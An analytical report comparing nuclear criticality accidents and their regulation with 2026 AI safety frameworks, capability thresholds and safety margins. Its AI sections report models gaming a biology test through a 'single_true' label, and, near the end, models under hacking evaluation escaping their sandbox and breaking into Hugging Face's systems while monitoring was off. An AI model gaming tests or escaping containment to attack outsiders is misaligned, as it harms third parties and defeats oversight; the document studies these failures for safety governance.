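According to the NRC, the licensing review had found "no possibility" that a malfunction or other failure could cause a criticality accident. This conclusion was defensible as long as everyone followed the approved procedure. The Nuclear Safety Commission later acknowledged that the reviewers had concentrated on the design of the equipment and paid little attention to how people would use it.

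That conclusion removed the reason for most other precautions. The regulator did not require a criticality alarm. The national plan for nuclear disasters covered large releases from power stations and reprocessing plants but left out fuel factories like JCO's. Local authorities had held emergency exercises in 1991, 1993 and 1996 and stocked iodine tablets, which help against radioactive iodine but not against neutrons from a tank. They had no procedures for a criticality accident, which planners considered unrealistic. JCO did not think the danger existed, so it saw little need to teach its operators about it.

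The reasoning was therefore circular. The accident was considered impossible because workers would follow the procedure, but the belief that it was impossible weakened the training and inspection that might have made them follow it. The same belief slowed the response when the accident happened. This is the main objection to using the same judgement of whether an accident is credible both to choose the safeguards and to decide whether to prepare for their failure.

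Asking the question about motive in the NRC's 2005 guide would have exposed part of this error. The workers poured seven batches into the wrong tank because of one decision, although this might look like a long series of unlikely mistakes. They had an obvious motive, because the tank made their job easier.

### The missing barrier

The 2.4-kilogram limit was an administrative control, while the column was an engineered one in which the 45 litres of solution would have been far below critical. But the column protected only the solution that workers put into it, and nothing stopped them from pouring solution into the tank by hand. Doing so also bypassed the equipment that controlled how much solution reached the tank.

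The plant appeared to have two safeguards, a mass limit and a safe vessel, but one decision defeated both, so the plant did not have double contingency. The tank had no second barrier, such as a narrower shape, that would still work if somebody put in too much uranium. The Nuclear Safety Commission recommended that plants protect such equipment by limiting both its volume and the mass of its contents. It also recommended that they assess in advance how easy equipment would be to use, since awkward equipment had encouraged the workers to bypass the safe step.

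According to the official accounts, regulators had several earlier chances to notice the problem. The NRC writes that they had not inspected the operation since 1992, when they moved staff to other priorities. The IAEA mentions a visit to the building in March 1995 that covered only changes to a storage room. In 1997, after a fire and explosion at a nearby nuclear plant, the regulator considered inspecting JCO but decided against it because JCO had reported no incidents. The lack of reported incidents was weak evidence of safety, since a plant can depart from its procedures for years before anything reportable happens.

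An inspector who compared the in-house manual with the licence would have found the unlicensed use of buckets. The misuse of the tank would have been harder to find, because it was not in the manual and may not have started until the day before the accident. But a reviewer could have asked how a plant with a 2.4-kilogram limit was going to blend 14.5 kilograms. Joyo's operator was also well placed to ask, since it had set the requirement. According to CNIC, a member of the operator's staff had carried out the building's safety review while on secondment to the regulator.

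### Whose fault it was

The inquiries agree on the events but weigh the causes differently. The IAEA, whose team visited two weeks after the accident, preliminarily concluded that it resulted mainly from "human error and serious breaches of safety principles". In *Human Factor Analysis of JCO Criticality Accident*, Furuta et al. (2000) agreed that the workers' actions were the direct cause and that no equipment had failed, but they called it a typical organisational accident because management and regulation had contributed to it.

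The Nuclear Safety Commission identified seven problems, from the workers' actions to licensing and inspection, and found that the underlying cause was a lack of awareness of the risk. It could not show how cost-cutting had led to the accident, but presumed that the pursuit of efficiency had weakened employees' ethical standards. A simpler and more convincing explanation is that the workers did not understand the danger and had an easier way to do the job. The NRC put inadequate regulation first among the causes, followed by a poor safety culture and inadequate training. It thought the workers would probably not have taken the shortcut if they had understood how the limits for this material differed from those for their usual material. It also concluded that its own rules and inspections made a similar accident unlikely in the United States and needed no revision.

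In March 2003 a court in Mito gave six JCO officials suspended prison sentences and fined the company one million yen. The sentences were lighter than prosecutors had requested because the court found that the defendants were not solely responsible. CNIC objected that the court had not called the people at the customer and the regulator who could have explained where the rest of the responsibility lay. The criticism seems fair, since a trial of JCO's staff could establish what they had done wrong but was poorly suited to investigating why nobody outside the company had stopped them.

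### Changes in law and inspection

Within months, the government revoked JCO's licence and amended the law on nuclear materials and reactors, following the inquiry's interim recommendations of November 1999. The amended law introduced periodic inspections of fuel-processing plants, which the law had apparently not required before, and a system for checking that operators followed their safety rules. The inquiry urged the government to make some of these visits without notice. A second law, on preparedness for nuclear disasters, addressed the failures in the emergency response. The inquiry wanted emergency planning to cover fuel factories, and wanted instruments that could show whether a reaction was continuing.

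It also called for an end to the "safety myth", the belief that nuclear plants could be absolutely safe, and for assessments that started from the risks. The chairman warned that stricter rules could have drawbacks, since closer surveillance might lower morale and severe penalties might lead people to hide mistakes. He left these trade-offs for later work and asked those responsible to carry out the recommendations as soon as possible.

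## What the record of process accidents shows

McLaughlin and colleagues reviewed 22 accidents in process plants, including those at Wood River Junction and Tokaimura. The accidents date from 1953 to 1999, but most happened between 1957 and 1965. The reviewers attribute the later fall to safer vessels, specialist staff, attention from senior managers and written standards. The fall is too large to be chance, though the record cannot show how much each of these contributed. As of 2020, no accident had been reported since Tokaimura, but Los Alamos seriously breached its rules in 2011 and later stopped much of its plutonium work for almost four years.

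### Twenty-two accidents in four countries

William Stratton of Los Alamos compiled the first edition of the review in 1967. The second edition, in 1989, covered eight process accidents, seven in the United States and one in Britain. The Soviet accidents were missing until American and Russian specialists began working together in the 1990s, which added 13 Russian cases. The three Russian authors came from the institute that oversees the four sites where their country's accidents happened. They used original notes and the recollections of people who had been involved. One of those people, Gennadiy Starodubtsev, spent two evenings in Los Alamos answering questions about the seven accidents at Mayak. The authors delayed printing to include the accident at Tokaimura.

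A history assembled this way depends on plant records and people's memories. *Systematics of Reconstructed Process Facility Criticality Accidents* (1999) examined 21 of the cases and found the descriptions too thin for detailed computer modelling, although hand calculations confirmed that the reported conditions could have produced a chain reaction. Some accidents may also be missing. The smallest on the list, at Windscale in Britain in 1970, produced about a hundredth as many fissions as the first burst at Wood River Junction. An accident that small might have gone unnoticed in a plant without alarms, and the Mayak building where the 1953 accident happened had none. If the early record is incomplete, accidents fell more steeply than the published figures show.

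The table groups the accidents that McLaughlin and colleagues list.

| Period | Soviet Union and Russia | United States | Britain and Japan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1956 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1957–1965 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| 1966–1999 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Nine people died in these accidents, and three survivors had limbs amputated. The American Nuclear Society counts at least 36 others with significant exposures. Those who died were within about a metre of the vessel, and those with significant exposures were within about five metres.

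### What the accidents had in common

Twenty-one of the 22 accidents involved solutions or slurries. The exception, at the Siberian Chemical Combine in 1978, involved plutonium ingots that two operators moved in and out of a glovebox in the wrong order. Liquids are harder to control than solids because they leak and flow to places nobody expects.

None of the accidents involved dry powder, but at the Electrostal plant near Moscow a powder became a slurry by mistake. The plant used a vacuum to move uranium oxide between hoppers, with two cloth filters to keep the powder out of the pump's water. In October 1965 it switched from uranium enriched to 2 percent to uranium enriched to 6.5 percent. Staff planned to add a third filter because of the higher enrichment, but restarted the plant before fitting it. Twelve days later, the water vessel went critical with 56 kilograms of uranium in it, though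 nobody was seriously exposed. Investigators found that one filter was missing and the other was loose. Staff were supposed to test the water for uranium every shift, but had not done so since the restart.

McLaughlin and colleagues found several causes like these behind every accident. People's actions were the dominant cause each time, and supervisors, senior managers and regulators always bore some responsibility. Equipment failure was either a minor factor or not a factor. As Wood River Junction showed, an accident can have several causes even when there weren't several working barriers to prevent it.

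The reviewers also traced no accident to a faulty calculation by a criticality specialist. That is some evidence that the calculations were sound, but many of the plants had hardly any specialists to make them. At Mayak in 1953, a single physicist handled criticality safety part-time.

No accident happened in transport or storage. McLaughlin and colleagues do not find this surprising, since storage is a simple operation and the transport rules require more protection than would be practical in a working plant. They must define storage narrowly, though, because they describe the vessel in the 1953 accident as an interim storage vessel, and Mayak had another accident in 1968 with a vessel that staff were using as a temporary store. Both vessels held solution that workers were still transferring.

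### Why accidents became rarer

McLaughlin and colleagues note that no accidents were reported in roughly the first decade of work with large quantities of fissile material, although Mayak's first came in 1953. Around 1960 there was about one a year in each of the two main countries. After the mid-1960s the rate fell to roughly one every ten years in each. If the 21 accidents from 1957 to 1999 had been spread randomly over those 43 years, the chance of 15 or more in the first nine years would be about one in a million. That probability is a little too low, because the dates were chosen with the pattern in view, but luck is still not a serious explanation.

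The reviewers attribute the rise in accidents to production growing rapidly while attention to safety did not keep pace. They think accidents then fell because managers learned from them and paid for safer vessels, full-time specialists and new measurements, and because the first written guidance and standards were introduced.

The evidence is strongest for narrow vessels, because it is clear how they prevent accidents and because several of the later accidents happened where people still used wide ones. After an accident in December 1965, Mayak replaced about 94 percent of the process equipment in the area with vessels of favourable geometry. Its only later accident, in 1968, involved a vessel of unfavourable geometry in an improvised, unapproved operation.

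Written guidance is harder to credit by itself. All seven American accidents came after the unclassified edition of the *Nuclear Safety Guide* in 1957. Only one came after the first national standard of 1964, but Soviet accidents declined at almost the same time. This suggests that no particular American document was decisive. It does not show that standards were useless, because Soviet plants were developing their own rules and replacing their vessels in those years.

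No country kept its wide vessels while adopting everything else, so there is no control group. Only six accidents happened after 1965, which is too few to separate the causes statistically. The review also gives no figures for how much material the plants processed each year. Most of the accidents happened at the height of the Cold War, when governments wanted as much output as possible. If plants later handled less material, or handled it under less pressure, accidents would have become rarer without any improvement in safety.

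The American Nuclear Society's explanation overlaps with the reviewers' but adds closer oversight, more rigorous hazard analysis and a "healthy questioning attitude". The society publishes the standards it lists first, so it is not a neutral judge. Still, safety seems to have kept improving. If accidents had continued at the 1966 to 1999 rate, there would have been about a one in forty chance of no reported accidents in the 21 years between Tokaimura and the society's 2020 account.

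### Alarms and going back in

Most of the 22 accidents continued after the first burst, so people who left quickly avoided much of the dose. McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that alarms and prompt evacuation saved lives. They are less sure about evacuating shielded plants, where no accident had exposed anyone to more than the occupational dose limit.

The Mayak accident of December 1965 shows how much a good response can achieve. A worker telephoned the laboratory for the uranium content of batch 1726 but received the result for batch 1826, which was about 138 times too low. Staff then loaded 2.2 kilograms of uranium into a vessel with a limit of 0.3 kilograms. An operator who was cleaning the glovebox around the vessel left as soon as the alarm sounded, as the training required. As more alarms went off, everyone else took shelter in an underground tunnel.

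Over the following hours the solution went critical repeatedly. Specialists tracked the bursts on remote instruments to judge when the radiation was low enough for a brief visit. They first added a neutron absorber by remote control to a neighbouring vessel, but realized after another burst that it was the wrong one. Two operators then went in separately to open the right vessel, each for no more than a minute. After an eleventh burst, an engineer dropped in a crumpled ball of cadmium foil, taking care not to disturb the liquid, and was out again in about 20 seconds. The accident produced several times as many fissions as the one at Wood River Junction, but nobody received more than 0.3 rem.

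Three years later at the same site, a burst severely exposed a worker handling plutonium solution. The solution went critical again, more weakly, while nobody was there. Less than an hour after the first burst, another person handled the same vessel, set off another strong burst and was also severely exposed. Much like the committee after Wood River Junction, the reviewers advise people to stay out until specialists have approved a plan.

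### Reporting mistakes and stopping work

People also need to report smaller errors before they turn into accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues blame at least one death on a supervisor who was too anxious to bring a process back within its limits before management found out. They recommend that companies and regulators encourage staff to report their own mistakes and "err on the side of learning more, not punishing more". They also want operators to have the authority to stop work.

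Stopping after an error is hard because the natural reaction is to undo it. In the 1953 accident at Mayak, the operators saw the solution foam, felt that the vessel was hot, and decided to pump the contents back where they had come from. The only reason the solution did not go critical again was that the burst had thrown some of it into another part of the equipment.

### The plutonium rods at Los Alamos

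Workers at Los Alamos made the same kind of mistake on 11 August 2011. The official report, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Management Concern* (2011), describes eight pieces of plutonium in a glovebox, four on each side of a loose metal bar that separated two locations. Each piece was in a canister that limited its exchange of neutrons with the others. All eight pieces together were too much for either location.

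To get photographs, a worker took the pieces out of their canisters, put all eight on the same side and used the bar to prop some of them up, defeating three controls in a few minutes. He was not authorised to use that glovebox, and he had seen the posted limits but not read them. He usually worked with tiny quantities, and he had already seen all this plutonium in one place when colleagues cast it. There was no hurry, since the pieces were due to stay in the glovebox for at least a month.

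The project's lead engineer came in, suspected a problem, and hesitated because nobody else had reacted. She then suggested that he put everything back while she reported it. The rules required them to leave the plutonium alone, because hands reflect neutrons, and to keep everyone at least 15 feet away. Other work in the room continued, and one technician sat near the glovebox for 20 to 30 minutes without knowing of the problem. The criticality specialists arrived about an hour after the discovery, because they had to walk ten minutes to a car park and then look for their vehicle.

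The laboratory blamed weak training, among other things. Each group certified its own workers, and the quarterly skills check could consist of confirming that their training was up to date.

It is unclear how close the plutonium came to going critical. The Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017), an investigation by a non-profit newsroom, reports that the amount was roughly 25 percent over the limit and suggests that a few more rods would have caused a disaster. Neither account gives a value of k. Limits normally include a margin for this sort of error, but the analysis behind this one had assumed that the rods were in canisters, so nobody at the glovebox could have known how much margin was left. Doug Bowen, then the laboratory's top criticality safety expert, told the Center for Public Integrity that the workers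 "got lucky", since nothing would have stopped them from bringing in more material.

### The exodus and the shutdown

Bowen also said that managers had delayed calling in the experts because they feared bad publicity. According to the official log, the laboratory contacted the criticality group about 20 minutes after the discovery, but Bowen remembers being called after about 90 minutes. Both times may be right if someone reached his staff first.

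Relations between the specialists and management had been poor for some time. In the mid-2000s, after the federal safety board warned that the laboratory needed more than three times as many criticality engineers, a senior manager replied that the laboratory "does not believe an inadvertent criticality is credible". The Japanese regulator had made much the same judgement about Tokaimura. Within about 18 months of the 2011 incident, 12 of the 14 criticality staff had left. A federal expert group reported in 2012 that they had lost trust in their managers.

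By mid-2013 only one junior qualified engineer remained, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017). Neile Miller, acting head of the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, called the director and recommended an immediate shutdown. The director was reluctant because he had thought he could fix the problems while work continued, but he closed the plutonium facility within a day.

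The closure was supposed to be short, and a 2014 trade report reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico watchdog, describes a gradual restart. But parts of the building stayed shut for almost four years. The laboratory missed 29 planned tests of warhead cores, and an internal estimate put the lost productivity at more than a million dollars a day. The laboratory had already stopped making new cores in 2011, partly because of the incident with the rods, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021). The shutdown shows how much work and money a laboratory can lose when it is short of specialists. It is weak evidence about how many accidents specialists prevent, since even a badly run plant could easily go two years without one.

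Retraining did not always stop crews from continuing work after a possible breach. According to a news report on the Los Alamos Study Group's site, a Los Alamos crew discovered a possible breach in 2017 and moved nuclear material twice more before reporting it, because they thought product quality and security required the moves.

### More production and less oversight

The laboratory has since rebuilt its safety staff. The Department of Energy's *2024 Annual Metrics Report to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) counts 24 qualified criticality analysts there in fiscal 2024. Seven were subcontractors, who averaged 29 years' experience, and the other 17 were the laboratory's own staff, who averaged only seven years. Workers reported more than 140 possible deviations, and 66 turned out to be infractions. All 66 were in the two least serious of five categories. The laboratory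 had rated the 2011 incident one level above those.

The Department of Energy takes the many reports as a sign of a good reporting culture. That is plausible, because most of them were not infractions, and people who feared punishment would probably have kept quiet. But workers repeatedly put too much material in one place or items too close together. A low count can also be misleading. Lawrence Livermore, the other main weapons-design laboratory, had only four infractions, but two were almost identical because managers had not dealt with the causes of the earlier one.

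In February 2026, Los Alamos workers removing a cutting tool from a glovebox found plutonium fragments underneath. They paused and reported a possible deviation. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 13, 2026* (2026) notes their response with approval. The board is an independent federal agency that inspects the weapons sites and advises the Energy Secretary.

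Production is now rising again. Defense Daily reported in April 2025 that the plutonium facility was starting to move to round-the-clock work. That October, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board wrote to the Energy Secretary about gaps in the facility's safety analysis and delays to safety upgrades, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Los Alamos plutonium facility safety systems need improvement, oversight board says*. A week later, only one of the board's five seats was filled, according to Shetty (2025), *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. In May 2026, the federal office that supervises Los Alamos had only about 75 percent of its planned staff and expected to lose more, many of them from safety oversight, according to the board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026). The staffing plan did not account for the faster pace of work.

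McLaughlin and colleagues blamed the accidents around 1960 on production that had outgrown attention to safety. Los Alamos today has narrower vessels, written standards and far more specialists than plants had then, so a return to one accident a year is unlikely. But outsiders are losing the means to check. In July 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that it was having more difficulty getting information from the Department of Energy than at any time in its history. The department had not handed over a draft plan for speeding up the production of warhead cores, which was expected to cover re-evaluating criticality analyses and controls. It also had not delivered the next annual report on criticality safety, due on 31 January.

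## Capability thresholds and safety margins in current AI frameworks

The NRC approves the upper limit on the calculated k for a fuel plant, but AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their own limits for dangerous capabilities. They also test their own models against those limits and decide how to respond to the results. They publish these rules as frameworks, in which most capability thresholds are described in words and most safety margins are judgements.

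Legislators have begun to build on these voluntary frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the laws that draw on them. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May that relates its practices to SB-53 and to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The company kept its own framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

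### What the thresholds describe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while a Critical model could open up new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

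Anthropic's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons and AI research. The table gives some of both companies' definitions. OpenAI's come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on one of its models, and Anthropic's come from the page where it records changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026).

| Developer and area | Level | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
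| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Critical | Find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
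| Anthropic, AI research | AI R&D threshold | Make AI capabilities advance twice as fast as they did from 2018 to 2024 |

Words such as "meaningful" and "many" leave as much to judgement as "credible" does in ANS-8.1. Anthropic clarified its definition in April 2026 because readers could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. That would be a lower bar, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power.

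The companies also change the definitions quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in less than five months, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The nuclear standard on training took fourteen years to revise. Fast revision helps the rules keep up with the models, but it also lets a company change a threshold that one of its models is close to reaching.

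### From test to decision: GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools.

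OpenAI acted because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. A fuel plant has the same burden of proof but must meet it before starting a process, whereas OpenAI was already training and testing Astra.

Over the following weeks OpenAI gathered more evidence. One test, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and a model has to turn each into a working attack. Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated because Astra had encountered old flaws in its training data. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a version with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws.

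OpenAI's experts also asked Astra to break into a browser and an operating system. They supervised the model for safety but were not allowed to offer it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on the browser. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked the model to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

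An outside company, Irregular, found weaker results on the best-protected targets. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one of its test suites, compared with 34 for Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI chose the higher level even though these results arguably fell short of its definition, read strictly, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". That seems right, because a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. The system card describes its results as a lower bound, since longer runs, better tools or further training might bring out more ability.

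OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the Critical designation on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later. By then it had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests with prompts designed to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI had also added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity and limited access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions. Its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The process from "cannot rule out" to release took four weeks.

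OpenAI had not prepared all of these safeguards in advance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, noted that the framework did not yet specify responses to Critical capability. OpenAI had released its first model with High cyber capability in February 2026, so reaching the lower level gave it about six months' warning. Yet OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company had defined its new security requirements only in the preceding weeks and was still implementing them. A significant number of training and testing jobs remained paused because they did not meet the requirements. OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

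### Numerical thresholds in biology

OpenAI's definitions for biology are also in words, but to help decide whether a model meets them, the company compares the model's test scores with numbers it calls indicative thresholds. The table shows the four tests for the High level. The last column counts every refusal as a correct answer, because a model that refuses may still be able to answer correctly.

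| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests with this adjustment, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. The company thinks two of those three tests may now be too easy to be informative and is considering dropping them.

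The adjustment decided the result of the practical knowledge test. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran separate biology tests on Astra, instead leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method Astra would have got 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, which is also above the threshold. With only 60 questions, though, a model that would get 80 percent right in the long run could easily score between 70 and 90 percent.

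It is also hard to tell whether these thresholds are conservative. Three are roughly the score that the top fifth of human experts reached, and the fourth represents the experts' consensus. But the High level concerns help for novices, who could learn a great deal from an adviser no better than an average expert. On the other hand, a written test leaves out laboratory work, where models may help novices much less. OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

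The thresholds for the Critical level have a weaker basis. OpenAI tests whether a model can predict the results of experiments, such as how changes to a human protein affect its function. It concedes that setting a threshold for such a task is difficult. For three of the four tests, it set the threshold through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. On the protein test, the threshold is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, and Astra's best result was 0.40. Astra also fell below the thresholds on the other three tests. OpenAI also ran a version of the model without the usual training to refuse, so refusals are unlikely to explain the low scores.

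Faults in a test can matter more than the exact threshold. In one biology test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of the model worked out that there was only one, because a label in the test's software contained the phrase "single_true". The researchers found this by reading the models' transcripts, and a numerical margin would not have revealed it.

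### Allowing for what the tests miss

A safety margin for an AI model has to cover two gaps. The first is between the ability a test brings out and what the model can actually do. The second is between what the model can do now and what it will be able to do before the next test. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy included a "scaling buffer" for the second gap. A model that passed was supposed to be far enough below the threshold to stay there even if the company scaled up its training sixfold.

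Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the safety margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. The margin had a definite size, but nobody could confirm that a model met it. Nobody could confirm a subcritical margin either if the critical experiments had not been done.

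In the same report, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That is a fair point, but a longer interval needs a larger buffer. If a developer scaled up its training tenfold a year, for example, training would grow about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six, and a sixfold buffer would last about nine months.

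Google DeepMind's 2025 framework instead set alert thresholds, which are test results meant to show that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

The gap between a model's measured and real ability is harder to quantify. Counting refusals as correct answers accounts for part of it, but not for cases where the model would have succeeded with better instructions. Anthropic found that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged that the tests were unlikely to have missed much and began tracking such omissions.

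The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits the companies that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for, among other things, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability and improvements made after the assessment. The code leaves the companies to judge how large the margin should be.

The most useful margin so far has been to apply stricter rules before a company is sure it needs them. OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026. Anthropic had done something similar in February, when it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which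 Anthropic's policy required only for models above the threshold. A company can apply this kind of margin without calculating it, but only if it admits its doubts.

### Who can stop the work

OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release a model, but other staff can interrupt work already under way. After OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began requiring automated monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in evaluations or in training by trial and error. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are paged. They are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

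The rule again makes stopping the default, which is a strength. Under these targets, up to an hour could still pass between detection and a pause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use. The company previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some training and testing with tools unmonitored.

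It is less clear who at OpenAI is responsible for the thresholds. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Anthropic has given more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body intended to be independent of the company's shareholders. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The company must also brief the trust regularly. These changes help the trust find out about problems, but they do not give it the power to halt a training run.

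### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first policy, according to GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of danger and the required safeguards were not ready. The company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy introduced published safety goals and regular risk reports covering all of the company's released models.

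In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The structure of the current version suggests that competition also influenced the changes, since it begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The usual argument against one developer pausing alone is that other companies would continue, so the careful developer would lose its influence and the world would be no safer.

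This argument has some force, but it is strongest when there is a lot to lose by pausing, which is also when a promise made in advance is most useful. The director of Los Alamos, for instance, was reluctant to close the plutonium facility in 2013. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. A company can use such freedom, as OpenAI did when it stopped some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. But outsiders cannot predict when a company will pause, and they cannot object that it has broken its word if it doesn't.

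Risk reports give outsiders something to examine. In October 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or training methods. If that is correct, the safety margin will shrink as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too. Anthropic also has to detect the change in time, with tests that it already finds harder to interpret.

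### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments on AI safety but no deadlines. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
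|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members check whether it is keeping to the accord |

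The controls concern how models behave more than what they can do. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That would cover a model that escapes from a test, but it does not limit how close a company may go to a capability threshold.

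The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies are due to hire them a month before the minimum standards have to be in place. Because those standards are internal, an auditor may only be able to check whether a company follows its own rules. JCO's in-house manual allowed the steel buckets used at Tokaimura, so an auditor who checked the work against that manual would have found nothing wrong with them.

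## AI evaluations that harmed outsiders in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models in their own cybersecurity tests had also acted against outsiders. OpenAI's isolation failed, Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake, and AISI had given its models access on purpose. All three had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and none was running monitoring that could have stopped the models as they acted.

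### What OpenAI was testing

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of its investigation, most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol itself played a smaller part. OpenAI ran many copies of the models as agents with software tools, and each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task.

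OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that it had made the models less likely to refuse and had left off the filters that block risky requests, to measure the models' full ability. The test also lacked two other protections that OpenAI's products have: standing instructions that tell the model to stay within its task, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they run. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software from its products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

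The usual argument for removing safeguards applies to refusals and filters, but it is much weaker for an instruction to leave other people's computers alone. It does not apply to a monitor that only alerts staff, because such a monitor doesn't affect the score. OpenAI already had software that searched models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight during the investigation, so the July version might have done worse.

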